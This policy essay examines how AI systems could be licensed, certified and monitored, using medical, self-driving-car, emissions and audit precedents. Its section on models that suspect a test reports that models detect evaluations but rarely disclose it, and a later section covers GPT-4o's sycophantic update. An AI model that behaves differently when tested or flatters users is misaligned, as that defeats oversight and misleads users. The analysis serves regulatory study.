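Illinois has rejected this approach for therapy. Since August 2025, state law has forbidden companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions. Companies can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The ban protects people from untested chatbots, but it has no exemption for one that tests have shown to be safe and effective. As with FDA review, a company may be able to avoid the ban by selling its chatbot as general emotional support.

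### Who loses the licence

| Part of a licence | Doctor | Doctronic's AI in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Education and exam | Medical school and a national exam | Company study of 500 consultations |
| Supervised practice | Residency, usually three years or more | Advance review for 250 patients, then later review for 1,000 |
| Scope | Most of medicine | Renewals of 192 drugs |
| Continuing duties | Regular training | Monthly reports |
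| Insurance | Required by some states and many hospitals | No minimum in the agreement |
| Discipline | Board can restrict or revoke the licence | State can change or end the agreement |

The comparison with a doctor works worst for discipline. Fear of losing their career gives doctors a reason to be careful, but software has no career to lose, so a regulator has to threaten the company or a person who works for it. Some pharmacy laws make one named pharmacist responsible for the whole pharmacy. Utah's licensing division instead agreed not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it means no individual's licence depends on whether the AI renewed the right drug.

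Public Citizen would keep a licensed doctor responsible for each prescription. That would restore the incentive, but the doctor would have to review each case properly, so Doctronic could save doctors little time. A named medical director who answered for the system's error rate would be a more practical compromise.

Suspending a large AI service would also be more disruptive than suspending a doctor. When a board suspends a doctor, other doctors can usually take on the patients. If a million people relied on an AI for 90-day renewals and the state suspended it overnight, about 11,000 of them would run out of medicine each day and need a doctor. Some would stop taking their drugs, so the suspension could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. A regulator may therefore hesitate to act, which makes a large company harder to discipline than a small one.

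Lesser penalties would often work better. The state could remove one drug, as Utah did, make doctors resume checking every renewal, or order the company to go back to an earlier version of the AI. An AI is easier to correct than a doctor in one respect. If it misses a dangerous interaction, it will probably miss it again for the next patient on the same two drugs, but a single repair can fix the problem for everyone.

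### Privilege for conversations with AI

A professional licence can also protect the client. Under a rule called privilege, a court generally cannot force a patient or therapist to reveal what they said in confidence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal courts for licensed psychotherapists and social workers. The Court reasoned that patients would not speak openly without the privilege, so most of the evidence it keeps out of court would never have existed.

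In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman called for similar protection for AI, because people tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist or a lawyer. Federal courts have not created it. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had produced with Anthropic's Claude and later shared with defence lawyers. Claude is not a lawyer, its terms did not promise confidentiality, and no lawyer had told the defendant to use it.

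The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge relied on an older rule that protects the work people do to prepare for a lawsuit. That rule would not help someone who had told a chatbot about an affair or a drug problem.

The argument in *Jaffee* is weaker for general chatbots, because millions of people already confide in them without privilege. A blanket privilege would hide a lot of evidence that exists now, including criminals' requests for help with crimes. The argument is stronger for services that people use as they would a therapist, and a legislature could limit the privilege to certified services of that kind.

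Before conversations with an AI service could be privileged, a certifier would need to check who can read them, how long the company keeps them, and whether it uses them for advertising or training. A low error rate would be the wrong condition, because privilege protects what patients say in confidence, even when their therapist gives bad advice.

Users should not lose the privilege because the company's certificate lapsed without the users' knowledge. Some states already protect a patient who reasonably but wrongly believed that a therapist was licensed. The privilege should also belong to the user alone. Otherwise, a company whose chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide could invoke the privilege to keep the family from showing the conversation to a jury.

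## Britain's immunity for users of authorised self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will protect the user of a self-driving car, rather than its maker, once the government has approved how the car behaves. A person in the driving seat will not commit an offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously while driving itself. The company behind the car is responsible to the government for how it drives, and an insurer pays the people the car injures. Nobody has this immunity yet, because the relevant parts of the Act are not in force.

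### What the car must be able to do

The transport secretary may authorise a car only if it passes the "self-driving test", which requires it to drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. The Act requires an acceptably safe standard and an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so a car can pass without being perfect. The authorisation also lists the places and circumstances in which the car passes the test, such as motorways in good weather.

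A statement of safety principles will guide the decision. The Act requires these principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". A draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought the standard too low for a machine. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure.

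The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and taking care around cyclists, but sets no maximum crash rate. The department expects British trials over the next few years to be too small to show whether a car meets a numerical limit. It will instead rely on evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. This approach is less precise than China's pass marks for chatbots, and a car that drives well for an hour may still respond senselessly to a closed road.

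### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the car can still pass the test. If the car breaks a traffic law, the transport secretary can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or make it compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance".

A company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, commits a crime. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. The government can also require the company to name a manager who is responsible for the information. Utah's agreement with Doctronic put no individual's licence at risk over the AI's decisions. The British manager can be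 prosecuted along with the company, but only if information is false or withheld, not merely because the car drives badly.

### One journey, from speeding to a crash

The Act protects the "user-in-charge", which it defines as someone who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised feature is switched on. Suppose a commuter's car is authorised to drive itself on motorways. She is an ordinary driver on the way to the motorway and becomes the user-in-charge when she switches the feature on there.

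| What happens next | The commuter | The authorised company |
|---|---|---|
| The car does 62 mph where roadworks have lowered the limit to 50 | Immune | Can be fined or ordered to fix the fault |
| The car asks her to take over, then hits a barrier before her time to respond runs out | Immune | Answers for the driving |
| She ignores the request, and the car stops in a traffic lane in the way its authorisation allows | Answers for any offence the stop causes | Must have made sure the car could handle her failure safely |
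| She ignores the request, and the car breaches its authorisation by swerving into a van | Immune | Answers for the driving |
| She takes over too close to the van for any careful driver to avoid it | Immune | Answers for any offence the car committed before she took over |
| She takes over in good time and hits the van through carelessness | Answers as an ordinary driver | Not responsible for her driving |

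If prosecutors charge a user with speeding, she must prove that the feature was on and that her time to take over had not run out. She will probably need the car's records to prove this, so she may not be able to rely on the immunity without access to them. The burden is lighter if the car swerved after she ignored its request to take over. She then needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

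The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user leaves the car where it stopped. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) adds that she must stay awake and fit to drive, and make sure any children wear seatbelts. She may not use her phone, but she has no duty to watch the road.

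Ohio's bill protects the company that obtains the certificate and makes it harder for the injured person to claim. In Britain, the company takes on responsibilities when the government approves its car. The commuter avoids prosecution for driving she did not do, and the van driver can still claim compensation.

### Insurers pay the victim first

The van driver's claim depends on an older law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting injuries and most property damage. The van driver must show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or the software was defective. The commuter can claim for her own injuries too, unless the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

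The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the van driver, such as the manufacturer. To do so, it may have to prove a defect, which can be as hard for the insurer as for the victim. But an insurer may have handled many claims about the same model and can afford to hire engineers. If it still cannot recover the money, it will probably charge higher premiums for that model, which gives the manufacturer some reason to make the car safer.

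If the commuter had altered the software in a way her policy prohibited, and this caused the crash, the policy could exclude compensation for her own injuries. The insurer would still have to pay the van driver, but could then try to recover the money from her. The same would apply if she had failed to install an update she should have known was critical to safety.

### Losing authorisation, and the wait for the first one

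The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent if the car breaks a traffic law even once, misses a requirement or no longer passes the test. The secretary can also suspend it while investigating a suspected problem, which allows a quick response to a new fault. The company can appeal.

The commuter might not hear about a suspension before she next switches the feature on, and she keeps her immunity if she could not reasonably have known about it. Laws on chatbot certificates could copy this rule, because users are no more likely to check a register of certificates before each conversation than drivers are to check for a suspension before each trip.

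The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves the safety principles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive them in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full system to be running in the second half of that year.

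A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened in May 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage by September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there that month, but they operate under ordinary private hire rules, with a licensed driver who is legally responsible throughout. Driverless services in London will also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

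### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

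Waymo, Alphabet's American robotaxi company, has nearly reached the first figure. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Chance cannot explain a difference that large. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo had about 180. Random variation might move that number by 26 either way, so the reduction would still be between 79% and 85%. An earlier study of insurance claims, which the Department for Transport cites, also found large reductions over 25.3 million miles, including 92% fewer injury claims.

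The figure is less informative about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, 270 million miles would fall just short of RAND's requirement. In Britain, where government statistics for 2023 show about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, the same calculation gives a requirement of roughly 600 million miles.

Waymo's comparison also depends on how well the company matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads. The British benchmark is stricter because it leaves out drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's record would still meet that benchmark for injury crashes unless careful drivers had over 82% fewer such crashes than the drivers in Waymo's comparison. That seems a large gap, but Waymo drove those miles in America. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly was "unconvinced"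 that such results would carry over to London's complex roads, and the draft principles require comparisons with British drivers in similar conditions. Waymo's record also isn't evidence about the safety of other companies' cars.

A regulator cannot demand hundreds of millions of driverless miles before it allows any driverless cars. Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles by January 2025 and added more than 210 million in the next 17 months, mostly by running a commercial service. A government can instead allow a small service first and expand it as evidence accumulates, provided it is willing to reverse the decision.

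### California takes permission back

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company had issued two recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

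Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not appear in a count of injury crashes, and a service with an excellent average safety record could still have a serious fault in an uncommon situation. California barred Waymo from the roads where the fault had appeared, without having to decide whether it was safer than human drivers overall. The city service, which gives more than half a million rides a week, kept running. A British minister could do much the same by removing motorways from a car's authorisation.

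The state had been harsher with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The car also struck the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

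The second reason helps explain why suspending everything made sense. A regulator has to trust the company's account of what happened in other conditions before it can restrict a car to those in which the car works well.

### What chatbots and agents could borrow

Defined conditions of use would suit many agents, because ordinary code can enforce them, as in the earlier example of a limit on transfers. An agent could also stop and ask for help before a step it cannot undo. The British rules would then require it to give the user enough time to respond, and to act safely if the user did not. A general chatbot is harder to confine, because a conversation about homework can turn into one about suicide within the same product.

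Chatbot companies already count conversations, but that total is less useful for measuring safety than the total miles driven by self-driving cars. A billion recipe requests are no evidence of how a chatbot treats someone in crisis. A company would have to count crisis conversations separately, which means classifying private messages. It would also have no human rate to compare the result with, as there is for car accidents, because nobody records how often friends give bad advice.

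Accident reports may be the hardest part to copy. A car crash leaves damage, and often a police report and an insurance claim. The British Act lets the government require reports from police and local authorities as well as from companies, so a regulator doesn't have to depend on one source. A user who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness, and the company may never hear about it. Agents that delete a file or send a payment leave better evidence, as long as the company keeps the logs. A certifier could require those logs and check a sample of them, instead of waiting for the company to report its own accidents.

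## Gaming of tests and failures of certifiers

A false pass can give a company legal protection, or access to a market, for a system that does not meet the standard. The company may have rigged the test, the certifier may have neglected its work, or the model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Certifiers and auditors checked car makers, websites and factories long before they checked AI companies, and their failures suggest which remedies are worth paying for.

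### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for diesel cars whose software could detect an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving.

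EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the violations involved about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, the cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the permitted amount.

The official tests missed this for years because Volkswagen had written the software to recognise them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation studied emissions from cars in actual use. Their results raised the questions that led regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would screen cars for such software from then on.

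In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The $4.3 billion total comes to about $7,300 per car, not counting a separate settlement worth billions over the 2.0-litre models. But a penalty deters a company less if it doubts it will be caught. If managers had put the chance of being caught at one in ten, the expected penalty would have been about $730 per car.

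An AI company could cheat in a similar way. It runs the service on its own computers and may know which account belongs to the certifier, so it could send that account's requests to a more careful version of the model. The certifier can respond as the West Virginia researchers did and test what customers get, for example by using ordinary accounts that the company cannot trace to the certifier.

### Meta's 27 private entries

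Meta got a flattering result for Llama 4 in April 2025 without needing secret software. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, a Llama 4 model.

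Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public. The Decoder reported that the experimental version ranked second but fell to fifth when the site adjusted for style, so some of its success came from how it presented its answers.

The site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta correctly labelled its entry "Experimental" but did not say that the result did not apply to the free version. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement also quoted by Willison (2025), and changed its policies. Yann LeCun later admitted, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

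The site also let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to Llama 4's release and ten from Google over the three months they studied. To test how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

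The gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score. A company that enters many versions and keeps the highest score is partly selecting the luckiest one. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The site's operators accepted some of the researchers' criticisms but disputed some of their figures. Neither the researchers' affiliation nor this dispute explains why two identical models scored differently.

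Companies can also train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and compared them on a benchmark that closely tracks the site's rankings. A model trained without data from the site won 23.5% of its comparisons. A model trained on a mixture containing 70% site data won 49.9%, but did little better on other tasks.

Repeated attempts to pass a test would be more serious if success protected the company from lawsuits. Suppose a certifier's test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time. A company that secretly submitted 27 equally unsafe versions would have a 75% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95^27), assuming the results were independent.

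A certifier that knows about all 27 attempts can make the test stricter. To certify a failure rate below 1% while keeping the overall risk of a false pass near 5%, it would need about 630 clean runs for each version instead of the usual 299. But it cannot do this if the company took the other 26 versions to other certifiers and did not disclose the results. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The equivalent for certificates would be a register of every attempt, including failures.

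### A privacy seal that few websites lost

TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal confirming that they met its privacy standards. One of its programmes certified compliance with federal rules on children's privacy. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe told visitors to its website that it rechecked every certified company each year, but skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and January 2013.

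TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. In March 2015, the FTC approved a final order that forbids the company to misrepresent its certification process (FTC, 2015). According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe maintained that it had missed fewer than 10% of its rechecks. Even so, websites kept their seals without the promised recheck on more than 1,000 occasions.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed recheck. Advocacy groups called this "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that the sum reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missed rechecks. A certifier that has to give up only a portion of those fees can profit from skipping the work even if it is caught.

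Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School had already found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were less likely to be trustworthy than those without it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data on more than 500,000 popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software checked websites for spam, spyware and scams. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

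A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. On these figures, an untrustworthy site was about twice as likely to have it. Edelman argued that TRUSTe had little reason to be strict because the websites paid its fees. The company had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a website to change anything.

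In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. TRUSTe and Edelman were also measuring different things. A website could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat, would count that against it. So the seal may have been accurate about privacy policies and still have misled the many users who took it as a general sign of honesty. BBBOnline, a competing seal, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found it modestly useful.

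Legal protection could attract the wrong applicants because it is worth more to developers who expect more claims. Suppose two AI developers are of similar size, but one expects $1 million in claims and the other, which is more careful, expects $100,000. Protection that blocks 60% of claims is worth $600,000 to the first and $60,000 to the second. If a certificate costs $200,000 and the less careful developer can pass the tests, only that developer has a financial reason to buy it.

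### Gujarat's experiment with auditors

The best evidence on how to change a certifier's incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they chose and paid. The safeguards looked strict, since an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

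Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the old system. For two years, the other group had new rules:

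1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the researchers had not simply hired more honest auditors.

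The plants responded to honest audits by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time. The researchers expected the rules to depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could still bribe its randomly assigned auditor.

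In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees, and software now picks the auditors. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state had not introduced on-site rechecks four years later. It had therefore adopted a version that the experiment did not test. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model and changed nothing, partly because they had no system of outside auditors to reform.

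AI certifiers would be harder to manage in this way. Two graders may honestly disagree about a chatbot's reply, whereas two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Random assignment also needs several qualified certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but Fathom thought only a handful of organisations could qualify under the early version of California's SB 813. Random assignment would still help with so few. If one certifier out of three is lenient, a company that wants leniency has a one-in-three chance of getting it when certifiers are assigned at random, but is certain to get it when it can choose.

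### New York City's missing audits

An honest auditor makes little difference if companies can decide that they do not need one. A 2021 New York City law forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13.

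These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has an exempt tool or uses no such tool. This fits CDT's view that the law's scope was too narrow. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool that did badly in its audit.

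Illinois's SB 315 avoids part of this problem by using a developer's annual revenue to help decide who needs an audit, because a regulator can check revenue. Under a voluntary scheme, by contrast, a company cannot benefit from staying silent, because it has to produce the certificate to get the legal protection.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this problem becomes harder to detect as models become more capable. The problem can arise without the developer intending it, so punishing dishonest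 companies will not solve it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests that change often | Companies train for the test | Some evaluators use them, but changing questions did not protect Chatbot Arena | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Register of every attempt | Companies report only their best result | Proposed | Companies must reveal failures and unreleased versions |
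| Random assignment and pooled fees | Certifiers please their clients | Tested in Gujarat, together with rechecks | Higher fees and less choice for companies |
| Rechecks by another body | Certifiers skip or falsify work | Tested in Gujarat as part of the same package | More skilled staff |
| Evidence from real use | Companies or models behave differently in tests | Exposed Volkswagen, but largely untried for AI certificates | Users' privacy |
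| Loss of protection for misstatement | Companies mislead the certifier | Untested for AI | Someone must discover the misstatement |

Secret questions are the easiest remedy to adopt, and Gray Swan already keeps its test items private. But companies could tune their models to Chatbot Arena even though visitors wrote new questions every day, because the voters' taste in answers changed much more slowly than their questions. Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to criticise. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats evaluators' concealment of some or all of their methods as a source of risk in itself. A certifier could reduce the problem by publishing questions once it stopped using them.

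Assigning certifiers at random and paying them from pooled fees would cost companies more, mainly because companies would have to pay for work that a cheap certifier skips. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly double what plants had been paying. California's SB 813 still lets a company choose and pay its own independent verification organization (IVO).

Rechecks need not cover every certificate. If a certification costs $200,000 and another body repeats one in five at the same price, the rechecks add an average of $40,000 to each. A certifier that falsified three reports would have a 49% chance of a recheck on at least one of them (1 − 0.8^3). If it falsified ten, the chance would be 89%. Rechecks at this rate would deter a certifier that cheats regularly much better than one that falsifies a single report for an important client, unless the penalty for being caught were severe.

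Evidence from real use is the only remedy in the table that addresses both a company that cheats and a model that suspects a test. According to J-PAL, factories in Gujarat have since installed devices that send the regulator live readings of their emissions. An AI certifier could similarly examine a random sample of real conversations or agent logs. The privacy risk would be greatest for conversations with people in crisis, which are also among the most important to check. The certifier would need users' consent or a reliable way to anonymize the data. Testing through ordinary accounts avoids this problem and costs little, although a legislature might have to stop companies from banning it in their terms of service.

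Taking protection away from a company that misled its certifier, as Ohio's bill would, costs almost nothing until somebody sues. But it does not help when the certifier was at fault. When TRUSTe skipped a website's annual recheck, the website might still have answered every question honestly. If an AI company kept its legal protection in a similar case, the people it injured would bear the consequences of the certifier's neglect. A law could instead make the protection expire whenever a scheduled recheck was missed, which would give companies a reason to make sure the certifier did its work.

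## Changes to a model after certification

A developer can change a system a week after a certifier has tested it carefully and honestly. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

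### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but there was no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company trusted the favourable results and released the update.

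The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had not actively publicised this update because it expected people to notice little difference.

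Suppose the earlier version had held a certificate for its replies to people in distress. If the certificate covered only the exact version tested, OpenAI would have lost its protection for each user when the update reached them. Someone injured on 24 April might have needed the company's records to find out which version they had used. But if the law only required companies to report material changes in risk, as Ohio's bill would, OpenAI could have kept its protection through the weekend, because its own tests had shown no such change. After the rollback, the old certificate could apply again only if OpenAI had also restored the certified instructions.

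### What can alter behaviour

A service can start behaving differently even if its model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

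| What changes | Example | Who usually makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A developer trains the model on users' ratings | Developer |
| Instructions | A hospital tells its chatbot to keep answers short | Developer or deployer |
| Tools | A chatbot gains access to patients' records | Developer or deployer |
| Memory | A chatbot starts to recall a user's earlier complaints | Developer |
| Safety filters | A developer loosens a filter that blocks harmless questions | Developer |
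| Serving method | A hosting company stores the weights less precisely to save money | Developer or hosting company |
| Users | People start asking a homework chatbot for personal advice | Nobody |

A change in how people use a model is the hardest to regulate, because no company decides to make it. OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A certificate based on the older mix of conversations could be out of date even if the company had changed nothing.

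### When to test again

A law could require a new assessment after any change, after a change on a list, or after a measured change in behaviour.

The first rule is the easiest for a court to apply, because the court only has to check whether the two versions are identical. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each certification cost $200,000, as in the earlier example, certifying all five updates would cost $1 million. If each took 18 days, the time SecureBio spent on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would spend 90 days a year waiting.

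The rule would also discourage prompt repairs. OpenAI's change to the instructions on Sunday night would itself have required a new assessment, so a company might leave a fault in place until the certifier was free. A law could avoid this by letting companies make emergency repairs before having them assessed.

A list of changes lets a company plan ahead and carry out routine maintenance, much as the FDA's change control plans do. The list should name parts of the service, such as weights, tools and filters. If it instead covers "significant" changes, the company has to judge which changes are significant, and OpenAI misjudged that with its GPT-4o update in April 2025. Even a good list only ensures that somebody runs the tests again. The GPT-4o update would have been retested, but a certifier using OpenAI's tests would probably have passed it.

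Under the third rule, the certifier keeps sampling real use and reassesses the system if failures become more common. This works whatever the cause, including a change in users. However, a monitor that counts wrong medical answers will miss flattery, and it can detect failures only after they have reached people.

These rules would work better together. The company could log every change so that a court could later establish which version was running. It could also have the system retested before changing a listed part. The certifier would monitor real use throughout.

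### How long a monitor takes to notice

Suppose a certified service fails in 1% of interactions, and the certifier wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of interactions it has to sample is approximately:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

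The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives (0.164 + 0.143)² / 0.02², or roughly 240 interactions. An exact calculation gives about 260, with an alarm at six failures. Rarer failures take far longer to detect. The last column assumes that a service has 2,000 relevant conversations a week and that the certifier checks all of them.

| Rise in the failure rate | Interactions needed | Time needed |
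|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | About 240 | Less than a day |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | About 2,400 | Just over a week |
| 0.01% to 0.03% | About 24,000 | 12 weeks |

In each case the certifier needs to see about seven failures at the higher rate to tell a threefold rise from chance. By then, about seven people will have received a harmful reply if it checks every conversation, and about 700 if it checks one in 100. A certifier should therefore check a large share of the conversations in which a failure would be serious, such as those with people in crisis. It can also run thousands of simulated conversations before an update goes out, which puts no users at risk.

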